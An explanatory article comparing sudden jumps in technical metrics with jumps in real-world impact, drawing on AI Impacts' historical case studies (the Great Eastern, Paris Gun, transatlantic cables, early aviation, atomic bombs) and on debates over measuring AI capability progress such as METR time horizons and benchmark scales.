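# Discontinuity in a performance metric versus discontinuity in impact

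## What is the difference between a jump in a metric and a jump in impact?

A technical metric is a measure of what a technology can do, such as an aircraft's top speed, the energy in a kilogram of explosive or an AI system's score on a test. Impact is change in the outcomes people care about, such as output, prices, deaths from a disease or who wins a war. A technology can improve suddenly on a technical metric while those outcomes barely change for decades, and outcomes can also change within months while every technical metric stays on its old trend. Much of the writing on this difference comes from people trying to forecast the effects of artificial intelligence, who studied the history of ships, bridges and explosives to see how often progress jumps.

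In those forecasts, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability and influence. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) separates capabilities takeoff, how fast AI's abilities grow, from impact takeoff, how fast its effects on the world grow, and points out that regulation could spread the effects over decades or hold them back until they arrive all at once. The distinction matters for how much warning people get, because economic figures may show little until long after AI systems have acquired dangerous abilities.

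### Measuring a jump

The definition most people in this debate use comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical trends by a small research group. A *discontinuity*, or jump, is a single advance that puts a quantity far above the extrapolation of its past trend. Its size is the number of years by which the advance came early:

size in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years since the previous value)

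Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature, are a clear example. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from about 4 to 35 kelvin, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a new ceramic superconducted at 93 kelvin. The extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took only one, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the size of the jump as 140 years.

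AI Impacts records jumps of ten years or more and calls those of a hundred or more "large". Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend. Because the formula subtracts the years that have passed, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of catching up scores zero. A researcher also has to judge where the earlier trend begins, whether it is a straight line or an exponential, and whether the new point clearly departs from it. Ten events had jumps of over a hundred years and were judged to depart clearly from the earlier trend. They came from 38 trends that the group had picked because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the count gives only a loose upper limit on how often ordinary trends jump.

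A jump raises a trend once, while a change in growth rate affects every year afterwards. The superconductor record did both, jumping with the 1987 ceramic and then climbing 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate. The two often seem to occur together. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted sharp changes in growth rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The boundary is partly a convention, because after two surprising points in a row, AI Impacts generally starts a new, steeper trend at the third.

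A trend can also steepen without any single advance standing out. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that benchmark progress at the AI company Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This estimate is of the rate of progress, so it could hold even if no single model had scored far above the trend.

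When a factory makes the first scooter of a new brand, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which the formula counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets these first appearances aside, because every metric that begins at zero has exactly one. AI Impacts doubts that a new technology could still "start high" on something important. If the technology mattered, some broader and older quantity, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, should jump too, and that jump would show up in the ordinary way. This test seems sensible, but it works only if somebody has thought of the right broader quantity and kept records of it, and AI Impacts concedes that it may have looked too little at very broad metrics.

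### From metric to outcome

Several steps separate a technical metric from an outcome for society. AI Impacts lists things one could measure at each step for the cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton. The technical metric is cotton ginned per minute under laboratory conditions. Usefulness is closer to cotton ginned per worker per day by the people who own the machines. Value takes into account the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton. Adoption is the number of gins in use. The last step is aggregate outcomes, such as a country's cotton output.

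A jump in performance can shrink at each step between the laboratory and the economy, even when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a new machine doubles laboratory performance, but users get only 50% more output from it because other steps in their work slow them down. If producers with a tenth of the industry's output buy it in the first year, the industry's output rises by 5%. If that industry makes up 2% of the economy, total output rises by 0.1%. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin may be a real example. AI Impacts estimates, from shaky data, that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton ginned per person per day. But Grace finds that American cotton production followed the same steep path before and after it, and that other ginning methods were still in use at least sixty years later.

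A link can also turn gradual progress in a metric into a sharper change in impact. This usually happens through a threshold, a level of performance, cost or reliability that the technology must reach before it is worth using for some purpose. Aircraft got faster year by year, but their speed made no difference to Atlantic crossings until their range reached about 1,600 miles. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates thresholds with nuclear fission. The number of new neutrons that each neutron produces varies continuously, but a chain reaction dies out if that number is below one and grows if it is above one.

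For current AI, the link from metric to usefulness is the doubtful one. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would only delay the effects, but Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the curve of useful work is also flatter than the benchmark curve.

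METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), points to one reason, which is that the models did worse on tasks that call for judgement and have no automatic check. When asked to design new evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff thought useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

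AI Impacts' data suggest that flattening is more common than sharpening. The 16 trends that tracked only a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the 6 that tracked something close to the product's purpose averaged 0.3. The sample is small and hand-picked, and some of the difference comes from trends in object size, which had especially frequent jumps.

A jump in the metric and a jump in impact can therefore occur together, separately or not at all.

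| | Impact smooth or slight | Impact abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Metric smooth** | Penicillin and American deaths from syphilis | Breech-loading rifles in the Austro-Prussian War of 1866 |
| **Metric abrupt** | The giant steamship *Great Eastern* | The first atomic bombs |

Some of these placements are firmer than others. For penicillin, AI Impacts has good figures on deaths but looked only briefly at how much better the treatment was than its predecessor. For the rifles, it found no jump in firing rate because other guns already fired about as fast. The rifle was also one of several causes of Prussia's seven-week victory. The atomic bomb is the most debatable entry. It was about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts finds no clear gain in destruction per dollar, though the evidence is weak. Even here, then, the first steps between the metric and its impact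 may have made the jump much smaller.

### Why "smooth" depends on the axis

Sorting cases in this way assumes that an observer can tell a smooth curve from an abrupt one, which depends on the vertical axis. A straight-line extrapolation makes the 1987 superconductor record 140 years early. If the record is instead assumed to have been growing by a constant percentage, about 2.9% a year, the same data make it a little under 34 years early, which is no longer a "large" jump. Choosing the exponential amounts to choosing a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios and exponential growth is a straight line. The choice of curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, which Grace puts about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, the curve that the warships of the period seem to have followed.

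Equal gains in a benchmark score may not reflect equal gains in ability, whereas a kelvin is the same size at 10 degrees as at 90. Lizka Vaintrob's essay *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves more of them is probably better at mathematics, so the score roughly ranks models by ability. But a sudden rise of 20 percentage points could come from a leap in mathematical ability or from a single new skill that lets the model solve 60 similar problems, and the score alone doesn't show which.

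Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI capability has no good y-axis. He compares two popular graphs. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, rises nearly linearly and suggests steady improvement. METR's time horizon rises exponentially and suggests an explosion. Lewis argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a 15-point gain corresponds to an eightfold longer horizon, so linear growth in the index is equivalent to exponential growth in the time horizon.

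So which spacing is right? Epoch calls its scale linear, in the sense that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, and warns that other things people care about need not be linear in it. Lewis objects that the spacing comes from an assumption in the model behind the index, which is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the AI system, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. With α equal to 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores just as well and would space the systems differently. Lewis admits that this alone would leave the broad sweep of the graph much as it is. He worries more that people keep writing new benchmarks to suit the newest systems, so that the ruler changes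 along with the thing it measures.

That worry applies to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon that October. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lewis notes that it also coincides with a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which separate systems about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Some of the measured acceleration could therefore come from the change in benchmarks. He calls his evidence far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would look much the same on these graphs.

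Lewis argues that time horizons measure ability badly, even though an hour is a real unit and Vaintrob lists time horizons among the more natural metrics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes at 50% success, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, a single version update would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. Lewis's explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

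A logarithmic axis, which shows each doubling as an equal step, may not fix this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. It finds that difficulty hardly rises at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains, and a system will seem to surge as it moves through the easier range.

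Impact is often easier to measure than capability. Deaths and unemployment are measured in units that people already care about, and Lewis thinks money is the least bad summary of AI progress, because the amount a buyer will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth. That amount doesn't show how much more capable the model is. He says coding agents have already transformed software engineering, yet the time-horizon curve stayed on its existing trend during that change.

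## Which record-breaking jumps had little economic effect?

Money is also a useful measure of the economic effect of older inventions. Some that were centuries ahead of trend lost nearly all the money their backers had invested. Others made money only decades later, or for a purpose their makers hadn't intended.

### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without stopping for coal. At its launch in 1858, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) finds a jump of about 400 years in both cargo capacity and weight, but it compares the ship with British warships because it lacks a long record of civilian ships. Sempere's *Discontinuity from the SS Great Eastern* (2019) puts the jump in length at only about 40 years, since the ship was not quite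 twice as long as its predecessors. These figures are compatible because a ship 1.8 times as long, wide and deep has almost six times the volume.

Brunel's economic reasoning was sensible enough, since one huge ship needs fewer crew than several small ones with the same total capacity and can carry all its own fuel. But the saving depends on filling the ship, and there was never enough traffic to the East to do that. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Great Eastern* also notes that no dock or harbour could cope with the ship's size. This seems a stronger explanation than the museum's other one, that the Suez Canal made the long route round Africa to India obsolete. The canal opened ten years after the ship was finished, so it can't explain the early losses.

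The owners put the ship on the Atlantic instead, where smaller liners already offered a good service. According to Shipping Today & Yesterday's *A dream too far*, passengers took fewer than 200 of the 4,000 berths on the first crossing, and the ship was never much more than half full. The first American visit brought in $120,000, but the company had expected $700,000. After $72,000 in running costs, the remaining $48,000 would have covered less than ten days' interest at $5,000 a day. In July 1862 the ship finally had a good voyage, taking $225,000. The next month it hit a rock near New York. No dry dock in the world could hold it, so workers had to repair the hull in the water, at a cost of $350,000.

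In 1864, four of the company's directors bought the ship at auction for $125,000, about 2% of what it had cost to build, which made it worth using for something else. They lent it to a company trying to lay a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in return for $250,000 in shares if the cable worked. The 1866 cable worked, and *The Great Eastern*, from the telegraphy museum PK Porthcurno, describes further cable work from 1869, including a line from Bombay to Aden. A later attempt to carry passengers also failed.

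The ship's engineering may have mattered more than its commercial service. It was the first ship with a double hull, which safety rules later made compulsory. AI Impacts says that one of the ship's designers may have influenced HMS *Warrior*, an iron warship of 1860 that was 77 years ahead of trend in tonnage. Still, no one built a longer ship until 1899, which suggests that for forty years other shipowners saw little reason to copy its size.

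### The Paris Gun

In late 1916 the technical manager of Krupp, the German arms maker, offered General Ludendorff a gun that could fire 100-kilogram shells 100 kilometres. The army approved it on condition that it was ready for production within 14 months (Porter 2021, *Back to the Drawing Board*). Its purpose was to frighten the people of Paris from behind the German lines. Height was a by-product, since shells travel further through the thin air high above the ground. The shells rose to 42,300 metres (about 26 miles), which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) gives as a jump of 227 years.

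That figure is doubtful. Grace puts the previous record at around one mile, which must be a mistake, because AI Impacts' own list has a balloon at 7,280 metres, or 4.5 miles, in 1803. The 227 years are calculated from a record of about 17,000 metres, the estimated reach of a German naval gun of 1914. But weather observers had already sent unmanned balloons higher. A photograph caption from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, records balloons that reached 23,870 metres in 1913. King Country Chronicle's *Twenty-Three Miles High* (1914), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes one from Pavia in Italy that reached 37,000 metres, and another from South Dakota that had reached 30,400 metres in 1910.

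If the Pavia report is right, the gun beat the record by only 5,300 metres. That is a jump of about 16 years of progress if the trend is a straight line from the first balloons of 1783 to Pavia, but no jump if it is the much steeper line from the 1910 balloon to Pavia. AI Impacts warns that its altitude data are especially likely to be incomplete, because finding every record means thinking of every kind of object people might send up. The gun's record for range is more certain. It bombarded its target from 120 kilometres away, while the previous longest bombardments had been from about 45 kilometres.

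Achieving the extra range made the gun worse in almost every other way that mattered. Its shells needed thick walls to survive firing, so each 106-kilogram shell held only 7 kilograms of explosive. The gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Each shot wore away so much steel that the next shell had to be slightly wider, and after 65 shots the barrel went back to the factory. Between March and August 1918, the Germans fired at most 367 shells, containing under 2.6 tonnes of explosive in total.

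The shells killed 250 people, 91 of them when one hit a church on Good Friday. Within days thousands were queuing at the railway stations to leave Paris, so the gun did damage morale somewhat, as its makers wanted. But the Allies kept advancing that summer, and in August the Germans took the gun home to avoid losing it. Its largest effect may have been indirect. The Treaty of Versailles banned such guns, and in the 1930s the German army turned to rockets as a replacement, which led to the V-2.

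### High-temperature superconductors

The ceramic that broke the superconducting record in 1987 was yttrium barium copper oxide, or YBCO. The discovery was a 140-year jump, and it shocked physicists, who had thought that superconductivity above about 30 kelvin was impossible. According to AI Impacts, YBCO belongs to the first family of materials to superconduct above 77 kelvin, the boiling point of nitrogen. It had commercial promise because engineers could cool it with liquid nitrogen, which is far cheaper than the liquid helium that older superconductors needed.

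YBCO is cheaper to cool, but it is brittle, so manufacturers can't draw it into wire as they do with metals. They had to learn to deposit it as a thin, carefully aligned film on metal tape, which was slow and expensive. Hospital scanners, the main commercial use of superconducting magnets, kept using a metal alloy and liquid helium because the alloy was cheap and easy to wind into coils.

The most prominent use was in nuclear fusion, which needs very strong magnets to hold hot gas in place. In 2021, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems used tape from the same family of ceramics to build a large magnet that reached 20 tesla, well beyond what the older alloy can sustain. They chose the material for its ability to carry large currents in a strong magnetic field, and ran the magnet at about 20 kelvin, far below the temperature that had made YBCO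 famous. The magnet came 34 years after the record and was a test piece for a power plant that nobody had yet built.

Progress also slowed for materials that superconduct without extreme pressure. Their record had passed 130 kelvin by 1993. It then stood at about 133 kelvin (−220 degrees Fahrenheit) for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. The average gain of 5.7 kelvin a year after the jump doesn't show this pause because it seems to depend on hydrogen sulphide, which later set a higher overall record but superconducts only under extreme pressure and is of no use for making wire.

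The *Great Eastern* lost its backers' money almost at once, whereas the ceramic YBCO had little economic effect for decades because manufacturing methods were not good enough and no customer needed it. Fusion could still make YBCO important.

### The Atlantic cables of 1858 and 1866

Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first working transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, and New Yorkers celebrated the cable with a parade on Broadway. Ships had been getting faster so slowly that the cable was about 2,100 years ahead of the trend in speed for a 140-character message. But the jump applied only to short messages. Grace estimates that anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

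The cable's insulation decayed, and the cable failed after about a month. At six words an hour, even a month of continuous use would have carried only about 4,400 words. The public lost confidence after the failure, and Cyrus Field, the American financier behind the project, could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. In 1865 the *Great Eastern* laid more than a thousand miles of a new cable before it snapped. The ship successfully laid another cable in 1866.

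This cable lasted, and messages that ships had taken about ten days to carry now crossed in minutes. A cotton exporter in New York no longer had to rely on British prices that were ten days old. In 1869 the British government and banks in India paid most of the cost of laying similar cables in the Indian Ocean, which suggests that a fast, lasting line was worth a good deal to its users. That is weaker evidence than a measured change in prices or exports would be.

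### Why the 1866 cable was different

The gun, the ship and the ceramic each set a record on one feature at the expense of others, but this alone doesn't explain their small economic effect, because the same was true of the 1866 cable. The cable couldn't move goods or people and was a poor way to send a long document. The difference may be that it was very good at the one thing that was holding its users back. A cotton merchant needed only a price, which fits into a few words.

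The transatlantic telegraph cable needed very little else to change, because land telegraphs already ran on both sides of the ocean and the merchants, ships and cotton exchanges were in place. By contrast, the *Great Eastern* needed larger docks and thousands more passengers, and the superconductor YBCO needed a new manufacturing industry.

The effect of durability is easier to isolate because the two cables ran between the same places and served the same demand. The first was the larger jump in years, about 2,100 against 1,300 for the second, but only the second stayed in use. The comparison isn't perfect, since the 1866 cable was also around 80 times as fast. Still, size in years can be a poor guide to which jump will matter more, even when the two are very similar.

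The explanation that nobody wanted the product at that price is the hardest to use in advance. It fits the *Great Eastern*, which was a bad investment at nearly $6 million and a good one at $125,000. But Brunel expected to fill his ship, so forecasters would have needed better estimates than his of both passenger demand and costs. Without those estimates, "no demand" mostly describes what happened.

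We can't tell from this how often large jumps have little economic effect. AI Impacts asked researchers to look for technologies that may have caused a jump "on any metric", as quoted in Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. The group then measured the jumps but did not systematically track how each one affected prices, output or profits. Such a search is more likely to find a famous failure like the *Great Eastern* than an obscure record with no consequences.

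The same list contains jumps with obvious uses. The George Washington Bridge, built between New York and New Jersey in 1931, had a main span more than a century ahead of trend in length, and by 2016 it was the world's busiest bridge for motor vehicles. The effects of nuclear weapons and the first non-stop Atlantic flight in 1919, which are also on the list, are harder to judge. Grace's impression is that whether an innovation sounds like a big deal is only loosely connected to whether it produced a jump, and she says it would be nice to check this more systematically.

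## Why did powered flight matter so little for years after 1903?

Unlike the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun, the aeroplane went on to change war and travel. But armies bought few aircraft before 1914, airlines struggled to make money from passengers until the mid-1930s, and ships carried most people across the Atlantic until the late 1950s. The first flight crossed only one threshold, and each of these later uses had its own in range, payload, reliability and cost.

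### The flights of 17 December 1903

Orville and Wilbur Wright flew four times on December 17, 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. According to their account in *The Early History of the Airplane*, the first flight covered about 120 feet in 12 seconds, the next two roughly 200 feet each, and the last 852 feet in 59 seconds. They flew into a strong wind, so on the first flight the machine moved at only about 7 miles an hour over the ground, though its airspeed was about 31. Soon after the fourth flight, a gust rolled the Flyer over and wrecked it.

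The National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer* credits the machine with the first powered, controlled and sustained flight by a heavier-than-air craft with a pilot aboard. "Powered" excludes gliders. "Controlled" excludes an 8,000-pound machine of 1893, which lifted off the ground at 30 to 40 miles an hour but failed because its operators couldn't balance it. "Sustained" means that the Flyer kept up its speed and landed as high as it started, which excludes the brothers' attempt three days earlier, when they launched it down a hillside and it stayed up for three and a half seconds.

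The combination was new, but the Flyer's performance was not impressive. The Wrights had stayed up for more than a minute in their glider that same autumn, so the Flyer set no record for time in the air. Wilbur had said in 1901 that once someone solved the problem of control, "the age of flying machines will have arrived", because all the other difficulties were minor.

### Finding a customer

In 1904 the Wrights invited Dayton's newspapers to watch their second machine. It slid off the end of its track without rising, and the next day it managed 60 feet. The reporters later heard about flights of several minutes but took little interest, because airships had already flown for longer. The machine was also dangerous, because it sometimes tipped over sideways in a turn and the pilot could do nothing about it.

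The brothers did not fix this until September 1905. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *1905* describes how, after a bad crash that July, they enlarged the elevator, the surface that tilts the nose up or down, by more than half and moved it further from the wings. On 5 October Wilbur flew 24 miles in 39.5 minutes, landing only when he ran out of fuel. In under two years, the Wrights' longest powered flight had increased 40-fold in duration and about 150-fold in distance.

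The Wright brothers offered their aircraft to the American Secretary of War, who turned them down. The British government refused to buy an aircraft it had not seen fly, and the Wrights refused to show it before a sale because they feared others would copy it. French officials doubted the story and thought the $200,000 price too high. The brothers took the machine apart and did not fly again until May 1908.

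Secrecy explains some of the delay, but it ended in 1908. Air & Space's *1908* dates Wilbur Wright's first public flight, near Le Mans in France, to 8 August. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The First Military Flyer*, he took up more than 40 passengers that year, and on 31 December he stayed in the air for 2 hours and 18 minutes.

The US Army agreed to buy one aircraft if it passed certain tests. Bradsher (2019), in *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*, lists the terms, which included carrying two people weighing about 350 pounds together, holding enough fuel for 125 miles and staying up for an hour. During the trials in September 1908, a propeller cracked and the aircraft crashed, killing the passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. Orville Wright passed the tests the following July, averaging 42.6 miles an hour over a ten-mile course, and the Army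 paid $30,000. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wright 1909 Military Flyer* notes that this remained the Army's only aeroplane for nearly two years. By March 1911, after several more crashes, the Army had retired it.

### The First World War

Even France, which took up flying early, had fewer than 140 aircraft when war broke out in 1914. By the end of the war it had 4,500 in service, according to *The War in the Air*, after building 68,000 and losing 52,000 in battle. The fleet had grown more than thirtyfold, but performance improved much less. Top speed roughly doubled, from 72 miles an hour for the BE2c, a typical British aircraft of 1914, to 138 for the SE5a fighter of 1917.

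Armies at first wanted aircraft mainly for observation, which takes a pilot, an observer and a few hours in the air. Wilbur Wright flew for more than two hours in 1908, so aircraft were probably close to good enough for this several years before the war. The biggest change in 1914 was that governments would pay more to see over the enemy's lines.

Peace removed most of the wartime demand for aircraft. The Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures, 1955* shows that American factories made 49 aircraft in 1914, 14,020 in 1918 and 328 in 1920, of which only 72 were for civilians. Civilians could also buy surplus military aircraft cheaply, so the fall in production exaggerates the fall in flying. Still, few people outside the armed forces had a use for a new aircraft in 1920, even though aircraft were far better than in 1914.

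### Why the 1919 crossing set such a large record

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* gives their speed as 106 knots, or 122 miles an hour. That was about four times the ocean liners' record, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the past rate.

As Grace explains, the 1919 jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic came from aircraft reaching a threshold in range. Aircraft had not suddenly become faster. However fast they flew over land, ships kept the record until aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles of a non-stop crossing. The record then reflected sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed all at once.

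Even with the range of an ocean liner, the 1903 Flyer would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too few to count as a jump. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, or 26 knots, and the fastest liners were averaging that by 1909. This comparison overstates the Flyer's lead, because it sets a top speed against an average over thousands of miles. Grace thinks that on a consistent comparison the Flyer was probably not ahead at all.

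The size of the jump depended on how long range took to catch up. The figure of 351 years implies that the liner record had been rising by about 0.22 knots a year:

(106 − 26) ÷ 0.22 − 10 ≈ 350 years

The 10 is the number of years since the last liner record, set in 1909. The same line shows roughly how large the jump would have been if aircraft could have crossed the ocean earlier.

| Year | Aircraft | Speed (knots) | Years ahead of the liners |
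|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Wright Flyer | 26 | about 6 |
| 1909 | The US Army's Flyer | 37 | about 50 |
| 1914 | BE2c | 63 | about 160 |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 351 |

The first three speeds are top speeds or come from a short course, so those jumps are somewhat too large. But by 1909 the Army's Flyer was about 40% faster than the fastest ocean liner, while its contract required less than a tenth of the range needed to cross the Atlantic.

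Long-range missiles followed the same pattern in 1957. AI Impacts estimates that the Soviet R-7 could carry a weapon across the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must reach a high speed before coasting if it is to go far. Grace calculates that even the shortest crossing needs about 7,000 knots, which would still have been a jump of hundreds of years. She suggests that someone watching rocket speeds gain on aircraft speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump. The same seems true of the 1919 jump, since aircraft had long been faster than liners and their range was growing.

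The range that set the record was too short for a useful service. Newfoundland to Ireland is only about half the distance from New York to London, and the bomber carried only its crew. Another crew had crossed in stages a few weeks earlier. Their longest leg covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole trip took more than ten days, longer than by liner. In data it has not verified, AI Impacts finds that the next jump equal to ten or more years of progress did not come until 1938, when a Focke-Wulf Condor airliner crossed at 174 knots.

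### From mail to passengers

Early aircraft were better suited to carrying letters than passengers, because letters are light and don't need to be kept comfortable. The US Army began the first regular American airmail service, between New York and Washington, on 15 May 1918, according to Wonders of World Aviation. A 1925 act let the Post Office pay private companies to carry the mail. The reference publisher EBSCO describes the payments after 1926 as essentially a subsidy, and says the young airlines often had trouble making a profit even with them. The airlines wanted passengers as a second source of income, but needed larger aircraft to carry them.

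The best known of these, the Douglas DC-3, first flew on 17 December 1935, exactly 32 years after the Flyer. It seated 21 passengers, enough for an airline to make money without a mail contract. Passengers had been paying to fly since before the First World War, so the technology for carrying them was more than twenty years old by the time the business could support itself.

Safety was slower to improve. Time's *Safety Upstairs* (1940) reports that in 1933 American airlines flew 22 million passenger-miles for each passenger killed, but in 1936 only 10 million. At the 1936 rate, a 2,500-mile trip across the country carried about a 1 in 4,000 chance of death. In 1939 the figure was 82 million, which put the risk at about 1 in 33,000. The improvement may have been partly luck, since there were only two fatal crashes that year. A third, with a full DC-3, would have lowered the figure to about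 24 million, close to the 1933 level.

The Saturday Evening Post's *Now Boarding* (2026) says that air travel took over two decades to become mainstream after passenger service began. Even that seems early for the United States, since Time counts 733 million passenger-miles for 1939, less than six miles per American. According to the DBnomics series *Air transportation*, American consumers spent $3 million on flights in 1929, $12 million in 1939, $82 million in 1946 and $480 million in 1958. These figures exclude business travel and are not adjusted for inflation, but inflation accounts for only a small part of the fortyfold rise between 1939 and 1958.

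Flying boats carried a few wealthy passengers across the Atlantic just before the Second World War, and regular services developed after it. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833* gives 16 to 17 hours for the first airliners, which had piston engines, and 7 hours for the jets that arrived in 1958. The fastest liner, the *United States*, took three and a half days in 1952. Aircraft did not overtake ships in passenger numbers until around the end of the 1950s. For about a decade, then, most people still went by sea although flying was already five times as fast, so something other than speed, probably the fare above all, kept them from flying.

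### A breakthrough or a demonstration?

The 1903 flight was a clear jump in ability. Nobody had flown this way before, and the National Air and Space Museum considers that the Wright design solved the basic problems of lift, propulsion and control. But any first flight will look abrupt if the only measure is whether a machine can fly at all. That measure leaves out the gradual work before and after the flight, from nearly 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902 to the redesign that made turning safe in 1905. It also leaves out everything a buyer would have asked about, such as how much the machine could carry and how often it crashed.

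The flight can also be seen as a demonstration that affected almost nothing people then cared about. The reporters' indifference and the Army's single aircraft both support this view. However, the conclusion depends heavily on the period considered. American factories built 43 aircraft in 1913 and more than 300 times as many five years later. The early effect was also small partly because the Wrights chose to hide their machine, which had nothing to do with how well it flew. The American record also overstates the delay elsewhere. In 1909 the head of the Army's Signal Corps complained that every other major power was building an aerial fleet, with Germany and France in the lead, although those fleets included airships.

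Both readings are right about what they measure. For someone forecasting the future of flight in 1905, the most useful fact was probably the rise in flight time from 59 seconds to 39.5 minutes in 22 months, because it suggested that aircraft would soon be able to do much more. But the forecaster could not have learned from it that the first mass buyers would be armies at war, or that it would take another thirty years for an airline to support itself on passenger fares.

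## Did the first atomic bombs change war as sharply as they changed explosive power?

Unlike the Wright brothers, the makers of the atomic bomb did not have to find a buyer, because the US government paid for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bomb. The government dropped its second bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, three weeks after testing the first in New Mexico, and its third on Nagasaki three days later. Even without a delay to find a buyer, most measures of the bombs' effect on war rose much less in 1945 than explosive power did.

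### From energy to destruction

One way to rate an explosive is by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. Grace finds that explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and then to about 4,500 in 1945. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled 7,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was exponential, and still more than 3,000 years if it was linear. It attributes the jump mainly to the much greater energy in nuclear than chemical reactions, and less to the chain reaction that releases the nuclear energy.

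A bomb with a thousand times the energy doesn't destroy a thousand times as much. Blast spreads through a volume, while a city covers a surface, so as a rule of thumb

area destroyed ∝ energy^(2/3)

and a thousandfold gain in energy flattens about a hundred times the area. Figures from Nagasaki roughly fit. The Department of Energy's *Proposed Declassification of the Yields of Retired Nuclear Weapons* (2000) gives that bomb's power as 21 kilotons, meaning 21,000 tons of TNT, or about 2,100 times a 10-ton conventional bomb. According to *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, it damaged brick buildings out to about 6,000 feet, against an expected 400 feet for the 10-ton bomb. That is 225 times the area, so about nine-tenths of the gain in energy had already disappeared.

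The same report, by the US Strategic Bombing Survey, which studied the results of American bombing, compares the two attacks with ordinary raids.

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | Average of 93 raids on Japanese cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bomb load | 1 atomic bomb | 1 atomic bomb | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
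| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |

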